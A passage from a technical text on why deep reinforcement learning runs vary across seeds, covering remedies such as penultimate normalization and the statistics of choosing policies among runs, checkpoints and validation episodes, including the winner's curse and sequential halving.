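On walker, ten test episodes were more than enough. On reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a small target, a third of the variance in scores came from the test episodes. Even there, testing each policy on 100 episodes instead of ten would reduce the standard deviation of the scores by only about 16%.

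### The cause and the fix

The answer lay in the actor's output. A joint can only push so hard, so the network passes its raw output x through the function tanh(x), which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of this function is 1 − tanh²(x). It is 1 at x = 0, about 0.01 at x = 3 and about 0.0002 at x = 5. Training has to send its corrections back through this slope:

∇_θ Q = Σᵢ (∂Q/∂aᵢ) (∂aᵢ/∂θ)

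Q is the critic's estimate and aᵢ is one component of the action. The second factor contains the slope of tanh, which is close to zero when the raw output is very large. The correction then almost disappears, even if the critic's estimate is much higher for a different action.

On walker, all runs seem to have entered this state early, with nearly every action at full force in one direction or the other. Most escaped and then improved steadily. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to the maximum throughout training. These agents still explored, because DrQ-v2 adds its random noise after the tanh, and they received some reward from the beginning. Their data therefore contained something to learn from, but the corrections were too small to change the policy. Nobody has identified what determines whether a particular run escapes.

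Tiny corrections could still be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Bjorck and colleagues tested this by limiting the raw outputs in several ways. The simplest, *penultimate normalization*, scales the vector of values in the network's last hidden layer to length 1. The raw output can then become large only if the final layer's weights do. For comparison, they also tried general methods for stabilizing training. They ran each modified agent with ten seeds.

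| Change to the agent | Walker mean | Walker standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (40 seeds) | 769 | 350 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor only | 957 | 8 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor and critic | 962 | 7 |
| Layer normalization | 952 | 14 |
| Normalized raw output | 952 | 17 |
| Penalty on large raw outputs | 956 | 15 |
| Spectral normalization | 776 | 128 |
| Learning rate that starts at zero and rises | 670 | 423 |
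| Limit on the size of each correction (two settings) | 676, 679 | 425, 426 |
| Smaller initial weights in the final layers | 386 | 444 |

If 7 in 40 unmodified runs fail, ten runs will include no failure about 15% of the time, so no single row is strong evidence. The pattern across rows is convincing, though, because all five methods from penultimate normalization to the penalty on raw outputs nearly eliminated the spread, while the general stabilizers at the bottom of the table did not reduce it. Smaller initial weights did not help either, which suggests that the raw outputs become too large during training rather than starting out that way.

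Bjorck and colleagues then combined penultimate normalization, the penalty and the early training signal for image processing, and ran the combined agent with 40 seeds. On walker, the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6, and the mean rose from 769 to 964. The chance that 40 runs of the unmodified agent would all avoid failure is about 1 in 2,000. The combined agent also tolerated a learning rate 30 times the usual one, while the original agent averaged a score of 26 at that rate.

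The standard deviation fell less on the other four tasks, from 90 to 41 on hopper, from 76 to 59 on acrobot, from 167 to 120 on reacher and from 221 to 183 on finger turn. Some of the remaining variation was probably test noise. If all the policies were equally good and their scores varied between episodes as much as the original agent's did, ten-episode scores on reacher would still have a standard deviation of 133.

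Because Bjorck and colleagues had picked these five tasks for their large spread, they also tested the combined agent on 16 others. Over all 21, the average standard deviation fell by more than half, though average scores also fell on two tasks, cheetah run and quadruped walk. Four of the five tasks with the most remaining spread had sparse rewards, meaning that the agent gets no reward for most of what it does. The agent trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. In these tasks, where almost all rewards are zero, if one critic always outputs zero, the lower estimate is nearly always zero, so the other critic learns to output zero as well.

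In an experiment with ten seeds, training the critics with the average of the two estimates and continuing the extra training signal to the end reduced the standard deviation from 284 to 24 on pendulum swingup and from 322 to 29 on a sparse version of the cart-pole. On the pendulum, neither change helped much without the other. Considerable variation remained on finger turn, where the standard deviation fell from 292 to 136.

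### Normalization in other algorithms

In 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood tested whether the remedy also works for PPO and SAC. They added penultimate normalization, layer normalization or both, and compared the min-max IPR-90 and median performance with and without normalization. For PPO, normalization generally narrowed the spread or raised performance, especially when they used both. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

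The networks may explain the difference. Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO networks use tanh in their hidden layers, where normalization can keep values away from the flat ends of the curve. Their SAC networks use ReLU, which does not flatten out for large positive values. SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, which discourages it from always pushing at full force. Tanaka and Mahmood did not test either explanation, and they kept each algorithm's default settings, so SAC might do better with normalization after retuning. A user can't assume that a fix for one agent will work on another, but can easily check whether the actions in failed runs are stuck at their limits.

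### Equal returns and different behaviour

Even when every run succeeds, the policies may behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used several seeds to train a simulated cheetah to run. One policy set off with a small hop, another began by walking, and a third started with a medium hop, then a bigger jump. These differences matter to anyone who adjusts the reward and retrains, because a new gait may come from the new reward or just from the new seed. They also limit what a safety check of one policy can establish about its replacement.

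Hussing and colleagues measure such differences by collecting states that the trained policies visit and comparing the action probabilities of every pair of policies in those states. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the distributions separate. Their method for reducing this divergence starts from *Boltzmann policies*, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for action a in state s, and α is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the choice is nearly random, and at a low one the policy almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

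Suppose two runs have critics Q₁ and Q₂, and let Δ be the largest difference between their estimates for any action in state s. Hussing and colleagues prove that if both runs use a temperature of at least Δ/κ, for some chosen number κ, then

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) ≤ 2κ

The proof is short. Write Z₁ and Z₂ for the totals that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action is

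(Q₁ − Q₂)/α + log(Z₂/Z₁)

The first term is at most Δ/α. Every term in the sum Z₂ is at most exp(Δ/α) times the matching term in Z₁, so log(Z₂/Z₁) is also at most Δ/α. The KL divergence is an average of the whole expression, so it is at most 2Δ/α. With the chosen temperature, this is below 2κ.

For example, a state might have two actions, with estimates of 10 and 9 from one critic and 9 and 10 from the other, so Δ = 1. At a temperature of 0.1, each policy takes the action with the higher estimate from its own critic more than 99.99% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 10. At a temperature of 2, each does so 62% of the time, and the divergence is 0.12. The policies are much more alike, but both now take the action with the lower estimate 38% of the time.

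High temperatures therefore make sense only while the critics disagree. A second theorem covers an idealized form of learning in which both runs recalculate all their estimates in rounds and share a temperature that falls as they come to agree. After t rounds, the error in either run's estimates is at most

γᵗE₀ + (1 − γᵗ) γ α_min log|A| / (1 − γ) + tγᵗ Δ₀ log|A| / κ

E₀ is the initial error, Δ₀ the initial disagreement, |A| the number of actions, γ the discount factor and α_min the lowest temperature allowed. Over time, only the middle term remains, a small permanent error that arises because the temperature never reaches zero. The last term is the temporary error from enforcing consistency. Halving κ doubles this term, so stricter consistency can slow learning.

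In practice, a run can't use another run's critic, so *Q-value Expectile Disagreement* (QED) compares the two critics that many agents already train within a single run. In each state, it samples eight actions from the current policy and measures the gap between the two critics' estimates for each action. It then averages these gaps, giving extra weight to the largest, and sets the temperature in proportion to the result. A setting called k adjusts the temperature, with smaller values making it higher.

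This assumes that two critics in one run disagree about as much as critics from separate runs. Hussing and colleagues found that early disagreement within runs predicted disagreement between seeds well across their tasks, with an R² of 0.77. But they compared tasks, so some of the correlation may only reflect that estimates are larger on some tasks than on others. QED needs the critics' disagreement to be a good guide in each state, which is harder to show.

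High temperatures can also push a policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. In a toy problem with actions between −5 and 5 and reward peaks at −2 and 2, Hussing and colleagues gave SAC recorded data only for actions between −3 and 0. With a temperature of 0.1, the policy settled on the left peak. At 0.15, it tried a wider range of actions, including many without data, for which the critic's estimates were much too high. The policy drifted towards those actions and away from both peaks. Hussing and colleagues therefore applied QED to two algorithms with some protection against this problem, SAC with layer normalization and MAD-SAC, which also trains its critic on experience generated by a learned model.

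They tested both on 18 Control Suite tasks with ten seeds each. QED reduced the KL divergence between runs about a hundredfold, with little or no loss of return at moderate settings. They also measured the distance between the actions of different MAD-SAC policies, because random policies have a low KL divergence even when their typical actions differ. This distance fell considerably too. At the strictest settings, MAD-SAC lost about 5% of its return and SAC more than 10%, partly because the agents learned more slowly. The critics can take a long time to agree, and on tasks with many joints the divergence often stayed fairly high.

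More similar behaviour did not always mean more similar scores. The variation in returns fell by up to half with MAD-SAC but did not fall with SAC, where some runs became unstable and failed. The reported measure of variation is the width of a confidence interval around the mean of the middle half of the scores. With the number of runs fixed, a narrower interval indicates less variation, but a few failed runs would barely affect the interval. QED is therefore promising for making retrained policies behave alike, but there is less evidence that it prevents failures.

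### Policies that one update can ruin

A policy can also score well while being very close to failure. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied the *return landscape*, which is a policy's return as a function of its weights. They took 600 checkpoints from PPO, SAC and TD3, with 20 seeds per algorithm. They made 1,000 copies of each checkpoint, updated each copy once on a different random batch, and ran it for one episode. The policies, simulator and starting state had no randomness, so all the differences in return came from the updates.

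For many policies, some updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. For the most fragile, this happened after roughly 10% of updates. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often it happened. In one pair of policies for a one-legged hopping robot, the more fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster than the other's upright, very steady hopping.

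Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing copies of the same policy and found that the two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The simulated walker fell over, which ended the episode. The cheetah, whose episodes continue after a mistake, got stuck and earned almost nothing, though it sometimes recovered.

This can be consistent with the earlier finding that walking policies tolerate random actions. That test measured average reward over ten good policies on a task where a fall does not end the episode, while Rahn and colleagues counted individual failures. An average can decline smoothly even if a few policies fail abruptly.

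They also mixed the weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions. Mixtures of two policies from the same run nearly always worked, even when the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. Returns often collapsed when the policies came from different runs, so averaging weights across seeds is a poor way to combine policies. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specializes in one family of behaviours, which would fit the cheetah's different gaits. The collapse doesn't prove this, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and a mixture of their weights would still be useless.

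Rahn and colleagues steered training away from fragile policies by estimating how well a policy would survive further updates and undoing any update that made the worst outcomes much worse. After only 40 steps, this had reduced the proportion of harmful updates more than ordinary training had, but each step required many additional simulated episodes.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. They trained PPO with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and discouraged actions in states where the predicted distribution had extreme tails. On four tasks with ten seeds each, the standard deviation of returns after single updates fell from 799 to 196 for the walker, from 234 to 58 for the hopper and from 106 to 77 for a four-legged robot, but rose from 265 to 413 for the cheetah. The cheetah was also the task where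 the original critic's estimates correlated most closely with actual returns, so Jabs and colleagues suggest that the correction helps only where the critic's estimates match returns poorly, though four tasks are too few to confirm this.

The choice of algorithm also matters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares how much random noise can be added to a policy's weights before half of the altered copies can no longer do the task. On simple control and grid-world tasks, policies trained with evolution strategies, a method that learns by trying random changes to the weights, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as PPO policies, depending on how failure was defined.

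### Which problems a learning curve reveals

An early stall is easy to see because the return stays flat while other runs improve. If the cause is the one Bjorck and colleagues found, the actions also stay at their limits and the actor's corrections stay close to zero. A user who records these quantities can stop such runs early. In the walker experiment, stopping the 7 failed runs halfway would have saved enough computation for three more complete runs. Some slow runs recover, so the cut-off shouldn't come too soon. If many runs stall in the same way, repairing the agent is better than training more copies, since the repair on walker removed the failures and raised the average score.

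A weak policy can be hard to spot from its success rate in training. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for agents trained to reach assigned goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Two seeds ended training with the same 48% success rate and had nearly the same rate over training as a whole, but one succeeded in 64% of evaluations and the other in 39%. The seed with the best training record ranked sixth in the evaluation.

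Even a separate test may not reveal fragility, because a fragile policy can score well every time while its weights are frozen. Fragility becomes a problem if someone continues the training, rounds the weights to fit a smaller processor, or perhaps uses the policy in slightly different conditions, though Rahn and colleagues did not test different conditions. In a simulator, a user can check for fragility by adding a little random noise to the weights of many copies and running each copy once. Testing 30 copies has a 96% chance of revealing the problem if one copy in ten fails, but only a 26% chance if one in a hundred fails.

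## Setting the number of runs and validation episodes

Repairing an agent can make its training runs so similar that it hardly matters which policy the user keeps. When nobody has found the cause of the failures, or a wide spread remains after a repair, the user can train several policies and select one. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Train n policies with different seeds.
2. Run each policy for a few validation episodes and discard those that clearly failed.
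3. Run the most promising of the rest for more episodes and choose one.
4. Run the chosen policy for fresh test episodes, which play no part in the choice, to estimate how good it is.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a selection of this kind for policies that drive in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers first dropped policies that missed preset thresholds. They then ran the rest on all 552 cars and, for the time-trial task, kept the one with the fastest lap time.

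The number of runs and episodes needed depends on the aim. Avoiding a failed run takes only a few runs and a few episodes. Finding the best of several working policies takes more episodes, and showing that a policy hardly ever fails can take hundreds of them. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### How many runs to train

Suppose each training run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n runs fail is then pⁿ. If p is 30%, the proportion of PPO's runs that failed on the pendulum task, this probability is 9% for two runs, 2.7% for three and 0.8% for four. Keeping it at or below δ requires at least log δ / log p runs.

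| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for a 5% risk that all fail | Runs needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 70% | 9 | 13 |
| 90% | 29 | 44 |

A user who only needs one policy that works can train policies one at a time and stop at the first success. If each run fails with probability p, this takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average, or about 1.4 when p is 0.3.

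The failure rate of a new task is usually uncertain, so the risk that every run fails is higher than the table shows. Suppose that rates of 5% and 55% are equally likely. Their average is 30%, but the probability that four runs all fail is (0.05⁴ + 0.55⁴)/2, or 4.6%, instead of the 0.8% for a known rate of 30%. After four failures in a row, the user can be nearly certain that the rate is 55%, so a fifth run is more likely to fail than to succeed. A mistake in the reward or a bad setting can also make every run fail, in which case pⁿ doesn't apply. After repeated failures, it makes sense to look for a cause before trying more seeds.

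### How many episodes reveal a failure

A failed run often scores so far below a working one that a single episode is enough to identify it. On the walker task, the variance estimates of Bjorck and colleagues imply that one episode's return typically differs from the policy's average by about 44 points. The gap between failed and working policies was roughly 900 points.

Bjorck and colleagues concluded that the noise from a limited number of test episodes was small compared with the variation between runs. That was true of their ten-episode averages, but on acrobot, finger turn and reacher, single-episode noise had a larger variance than the policies' true performance did.

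On Reacher, a good policy can look like a failure. The average score was 678, and single-episode noise had a standard deviation of about 420. A policy that scored 940 in 72% of its episodes and zero in the rest would produce the same figures. If the real policies behaved roughly like this, a single zero would be weak evidence of failure, but such a policy would score three zeros in a row only about 2% of the time.

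For tasks like this, a reasonable rule is to discard a policy only if it fails every one of several episodes. With three episodes, the rule removes every policy that never succeeds, and it wrongly removes a policy with a 70% success rate only 2.7% of the time. A policy that succeeds in 10% of episodes has a 27% chance of passing, but the next round of tests will probably show its low success rate.

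### Choosing the best of several working policies

The policies that remain may differ by less than the episode noise. Let s_b and s_w be the square roots of B and W in the two-part model, with the failed runs left out. The share of the variance of an m-episode average that comes from real differences between policies is then

r² = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²/m)

Here r is the correlation between a policy's measured average and its true performance. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, a policy whose measured average is d points above the overall mean μ has a true performance only r²d points above μ, on average.

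Let E_n be the expected maximum of n scores from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is 1.54 for ten scores. The measured averages have a standard deviation of s_b/r, so the highest of them has an expected value of μ + E_n × s_b/r. Multiplying the excess over μ by r² gives the expected gain in true performance:

gain = s_b × r × E_n

This is the expected advantage over picking one of the working policies at random. The amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true performance is, on average,

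overstatement = gain × (1 − r²)/r²

The table applies both formulas to ten working policies with s_b = 100 and s_w = 150.

| Episodes per policy (m) | r | Expected gain | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 85 | 192 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 128 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 139 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 146 | 16 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 154 | 0 |

One validation episode per policy gets more than half of the possible gain, and five get 83%. The winner's score is much less reliable than the choice itself. After one episode each, the winner typically scores 277 points above the mean but is actually only 85 points better than average.

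Here, n is the number of working policies. If three of the ten runs fail, n is seven, and the expected gain with five validation episodes per policy falls from 128 to about 112 points.

A user can estimate both standard deviations from the validation episodes. The variance of each policy's returns, averaged over the policies, estimates s_w². Subtracting s_w²/m from the variance of the policies' averages estimates s_b². For example, if the averages over five episodes have a standard deviation of 120, and s_w is 150, then s_b² is about 14,400 − 4,500 = 9,900, so s_b is about 99. An estimate of s_b² near or below zero means the episodes provide no evidence of real differences between the policies. With ten policies the estimate is rough, because even without episode noise, a standard deviation calculated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter.

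With failed runs included, the agent that Bjorck and colleagues studied had an r after one episode of about 0.98 or higher on walker and hopper, 0.58 on acrobot, 0.53 on finger turn and 0.41 on reacher. After ten episodes, the last three values rose to 0.91, 0.89 and 0.82. These figures come from only ten runs per task. In the larger set of 40 runs, the ten-episode scores on reacher varied less, which suggests that r there is nearer 0.6 than 0.8.

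Selection can also improve the score very little. After penultimate normalization of the actor, the walker scores had a standard deviation of 8, so even with perfect measurement, the best of ten policies would be only about 12 points better than average. The formula can also overestimate the gain when many policies are close to the maximum possible score, because the best policy can't be far above the others.

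### The winner's curse

The overstatement in the table is an example of the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the problem for decisions in general and shows that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased.

On average, the chosen policy's validation score is at least as high as its true performance, and usually higher, even if scores don't follow a bell curve. The user chooses the policy with the highest score, so that score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. The best policy's score equals its true performance on average, and its true performance is at least as high as the chosen policy's.

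The size of the error depends on how close the candidates are. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with equal gaps between their true values. The following table uses the values from their 2007 correction, because the original figures contained a simulation error. Gaps and overstatements are in standard deviations of the noise in each estimate.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Probability of choosing the best | Expected overstatement |
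|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With s_w = 150, running nine episodes per policy reduces the noise in each policy's average score to a standard deviation of 50 points. If the true scores of three finalists are spaced 50 points apart, the user will choose the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen policy's measured score will be about 27 points too high on average.

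The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again with fresh test episodes. With s_w = 150, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 15 points. This works only if the test doesn't affect the choice. If the winner does badly and the user switches to the runner-up, the test has become part of the selection, and the runner-up needs its own fresh test.

As another remedy, Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the overall mean. Under the bell-curve model, the right adjustment multiplies a policy's distance from the mean by r². If the pool averages 500 and the winner scored 700 over five episodes, the adjusted estimate is 500 + 0.69 × 200, or 638. Adjusted scores also allow fairer comparisons between policies with different numbers of episodes. In the same pool, a policy that averaged 720 over two episodes has an adjusted score of 604, while one that averaged 680 over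 twenty has an adjusted score of 662, so the second is the better choice.

The accuracy of the adjustment depends on how accurate the estimates of the mean and r are. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a more elaborate version in simulations and on real data at Meta. It reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions. Fresh episodes are still better for a final estimate because they don't require a model of how the policies vary.

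Screening results still help rank the shortlist, so the user should combine them with results from the later episodes when choosing a policy, but leave both sets of results out of the final estimate.

### More runs or more episodes

If a user has ten working policies and tests each for five episodes, the expected gain is 128 points. Testing each for twenty episodes would raise it to 146 points and take 150 more episodes. Training ten more policies instead, and testing each of them for five episodes, would raise it to 155 points, but would take over 10,000 more episodes if a training run takes 1,000, as it did for Bjorck and colleagues. It therefore usually makes sense to test the existing policies thoroughly before training more.

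The balance changes if training happens in a simulator and validation on a real robot, where each episode takes a person's time. Suppose training takes almost no effort and the user has time for 50 robot episodes in total. With the same s_b and s_w, the expected gain is 105 points for five policies with ten episodes each, 128 for ten policies with five each, 135 for 25 policies with two each, and 125 for 50 policies with one each. Adding policies helps at first, but each one gets fewer episodes, and eventually the measurements are too noisy for more policies to help.

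Checkpoints provide more candidates without more training, and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing among them by validation. But checkpoints from one run share much of their history, so ten of them usually vary less than ten separate runs, and the formula with E_n will overestimate the gain.

### Tasks that end in success or failure

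Many robot tests record only whether the robot completed the task, and such results are noisy. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 70% and 90%, and each runs for ten episodes. The worse policy gets more successes 7% of the time, and the two tie 12% of the time. If the user breaks ties with a coin flip, they pick the worse policy about 13% of the time. The error rate falls to about 5% with twenty episodes each and 2% with thirty.

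Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AnyRank* that robot researchers usually compare policies on 20 to 30 trials each. With 25 trials each, a policy with a 70% success rate will beat one with an 80% rate about 21% of the time.

Ordinary significance tests assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance, so checking repeatedly and stopping once one of two finalists is clearly ahead increases the risk of a false conclusion. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test for success-or-failure data that lets the user stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one for graded scores, such as how much of a task the robot completed.

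Badithela and colleagues extend this approach to ranking many policies. Their method, AnyRank, directs more trials to policies that are hard to separate and limits the probability of any mistake in the ranking. It needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other methods with such a guarantee. In tests with synthetic data, a complete ranking at 90% confidence still took 1,554 trials for five policies and 3,259 for ten. On 5,106 real robot evaluations of seven policies, AnyRank separated the two worst from the rest but could not order the top five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46.

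These numbers are needed to prove a ranking, but a user who only has to install one policy doesn't need that proof. If two policies are so close that thousands of trials can't distinguish them, choosing the worse one lowers the success rate very little. In the example of the 70% and 90% policies, ten episodes each lead to the wrong choice 13% of the time, so the average loss is only 2.6 percentage points of success. Ten episodes each are far too few to support a public claim that one policy is better.

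### What a clean record cannot rule out

A policy that completes all its validation episodes may still fail often. If its true failure rate is f, it gets through m independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
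|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 episodes, the limit is close to 3/m.

The limits apply only to a policy that the user picked before seeing the results. Suppose ten policies all have a true failure rate of 26%. Each has a 5% chance of completing ten episodes without a failure, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A user who then picks a policy with no failures and reports that its failure rate is below 26% is wrong because of the winner's curse. Fresh test episodes avoid this problem, but the user needs 299 of them, all successful, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

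### Using the same starting states

Some starting states are harder than others, so a policy can win because it drew easy ones. If every policy starts from the same set of states, the difficulty affects all of them and partly cancels out. Let ρ be the correlation between two policies' returns when they start from the same state. The noise in the difference between their averages then has variance

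2 s_w² (1 − ρ) / m

If ρ is 0.5, using common starting states reduces the noise as much as doubling the number of episodes. In the illustration with ten policies, starting the five episodes from common states instead of separate ones would raise the expected gain from 128 to 139 points, the same as running ten episodes from separate states. If different policies do poorly from different states, ρ may be close to zero, and using common states will then help little.

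*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses the same starting conditions to choose between checkpoints. Returns in its task vary widely and their distribution has two peaks, so with too few episodes a checkpoint can look better just because its starts were easy. The researchers tested some of their agents at every checkpoint on 100 fixed seeds. Whenever the average rose from one checkpoint to the next, they applied a paired t-test, which compares results seed by seed, to 10 seeds, then 20, and so on. They found that 50 seeds were enough to distinguish typical improvements from chance at the 5% level, and used the same 50 in every evaluation.

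These researchers used at least ten times as many episodes as a quick screening because they were looking for small differences between checkpoints, which are much harder to detect than a failed run. Repeatedly choosing policies on the same 50 seeds can also favour one that happens to do well on those seeds. The final test should therefore use new starting states as well as new episodes.

### Spending episodes where the choice is close

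Giving every policy the same number of episodes wastes many of them on policies that are unlikely to be the best. Statisticians call the general problem *best-arm identification*, after a gambler who has a limited number of plays to find the best of several slot machines. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) proposes algorithms for this problem and proves that they come close to the theoretical limit. Its method for when the total number of episodes is fixed, called *sequential halving* or *successive halving*, tests all candidates equally, discards the worse half, and repeats until one remains.

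*A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives the number of trials per candidate in each round. With n candidates at the start, S still in the running, and a total of T trials, it is

T / (S × log₂ n)

with the logarithm rounded up and the result rounded down. For 16 policies and 64 episodes, there are four rounds of 16 episodes each.

| Round | Policies | Episodes per policy | Total so far per surviving policy |
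|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Each finalist runs for 15 episodes, compared with 4 per policy under equal shares. With s_b = 100 and s_w = 150, equal shares give an expected gain of 141 points. By a rough calculation, halving gives about 150 if the user keeps the results of earlier rounds. Equal shares would need about a hundred episodes to match that.

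The first round is the weak point because one unlucky episode can eliminate a good policy. In this example, the best of the 16 policies falls in the discarded half about one time in eight. The user usually still ends up with a good policy because others are nearly as good. On a task like reacher, where good policies sometimes score zero, starting with two or three episodes per policy would be safer.

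Some policies' returns also vary more between episodes than others'. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends sequential halving to this case. The natural adjustment is to give the more variable policies more of each round's episodes, since their average returns take more episodes to estimate precisely.

A *race* sets the number of episodes for each policy as results come in. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used races inside a learning algorithm that repeatedly ranks candidate policies. In each round, every undecided policy runs for one more episode. A policy leaves the race once its confidence interval is clearly above or below those of enough competitors. They point out that very bad policies can be identified after just a few episodes, while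 close competitors need many more.

The intervals in a race can be very wide because they have to be valid for any distribution of returns within a known range. For a range of width R and t episodes, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the measured average is within

R √(log(2/δ) / 2t)

of the true one. With returns between 0 and 1,000, ten episodes and 95% confidence, this is 430 points either way. The intervals of a policy worth 850 and a failed one worth 0 would still just overlap, although anyone looking at the scores could tell them apart. An alternative interval that uses the measured spread of the returns is narrower for consistent policies, but for a spread of 50 points this is only true beyond about a hundred episodes. Races therefore suit simulators, where episodes are plentiful, while halving is more practical for a few dozen episodes on a robot.

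### Preferring a consistent policy

So far, the best policy has been the one with the highest expected return. The score that Flageat and colleagues recommend to users who also want consistency is

LCB = P − ασ

where P is the average return, σ is a measure of the policy's episode noise, and α is a number that the user chooses. With α = 0, this is the ordinary average.

Although LCB stands for lower confidence bound, the penalty in the LCB score doesn't shrink as the number of episodes grows. A true confidence bound for the average subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which does shrink. Suppose policy A averages 800 with a standard deviation of 300, and policy B averages 760 with a standard deviation of 50. With α = 1 and the standard deviation as σ, their LCB scores are 500 and 710, regardless of the number of episodes. The usual 95% lower confidence bounds after ten episodes are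 about 626 and 731, which also favour B, but after 1,000 episodes they are about 784 and 757, which favour A. A confidence bound therefore helps users avoid policies that only seem good because of limited testing, while the LCB score favours consistency even after extensive testing.

The value of α depends on how much average return the user would give up and on how σ is measured. Flageat and colleagues use the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the returns from their own median. On a simulated four-legged robot with varying starting states, SAC had a typical average return of 7,269, compared with 5,306 for evolution strategies. The median absolute deviations were only 1.7 and 0.3, so only a very large α changed the order. At α = 2,000, SAC scored 3,646 and evolution strategies scored 4,627.

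The median absolute deviation can miss occasional failures because it is resistant to outliers. If the robot cook burns the eggs in 15% of episodes and its superb breakfasts all earn the same return, more than half of its returns equal the median. Its median absolute deviation is then zero, so its LCB score includes no penalty, whatever the value of α. The standard deviation and a simple count of failures both take the burnt eggs into account.

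## Choosing among runs and checkpoints: what the experiments show

According to the calculations so far, a few validation episodes should be enough to weed out failed runs, and a few more should find one of the better policies. Very few control studies test this directly by reporting how much results varied before and after discarding the poor runs. There is more evidence about choosing among the checkpoints of a single run, which protects against a policy that gets worse late in training but not against a run that never learned.

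### Results before and after selection

A small experiment in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), on controlling the flow around a rotating cylinder, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The researchers trained PPO with three seeds and scored each run at three points in training. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Seed | After 8,192 steps | After 16,384 | After 32,768 (final) | Best checkpoint |
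|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.11 | 2.29 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.53 | −5.19 | −4.30 | 1.53 |
| Mean | 1.82 | −0.64 | 0.20 | 2.24 |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | 3.99 | 3.92 | 0.80 |

Keeping each run's best checkpoint instead of its final policy raises the mean from 0.20 to 2.24 and cuts the standard deviation from 3.92 to 0.80. Nearly all of the improvement comes from seed 2, which collapsed after the first measurement. Both of its later scores are far below zero, so the collapse was probably real, not an unlucky test. Discarding seed 2 would have worked about as well, since the final policies of the other two seeds average 2.46.

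These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of selection. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the checkpoints by the same scores they reported, so the winner's curse applies. Also, only one of the three seeds collapsed, which is too little evidence to estimate reliably how often such a rescue would succeed.

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, used many more episodes for the final evaluation than for choosing a policy. Their policies set the heating or cooling power for a bedroom in a Swiss apartment every 15 minutes. The simulator is a neural network fitted to measurements from the apartment and designed so that, for example, heating always warms the room. The reward penalizes energy use and uncomfortable temperatures, so every score is negative.

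They trained ten agents with TD3, each with a different seed. After every 5,000 steps, or slightly over 50 days of simulated time, they tested each agent on 50 episodes. They then took the best checkpoint from each run and measured it on almost 2,000 three-day episodes. Both sets of episodes came from the same validation data, and episodes could overlap in time, so the second set contains less information than 2,000 independent episodes would. It is still large enough to remove most of the luck in choosing a checkpoint using only 50 episodes.

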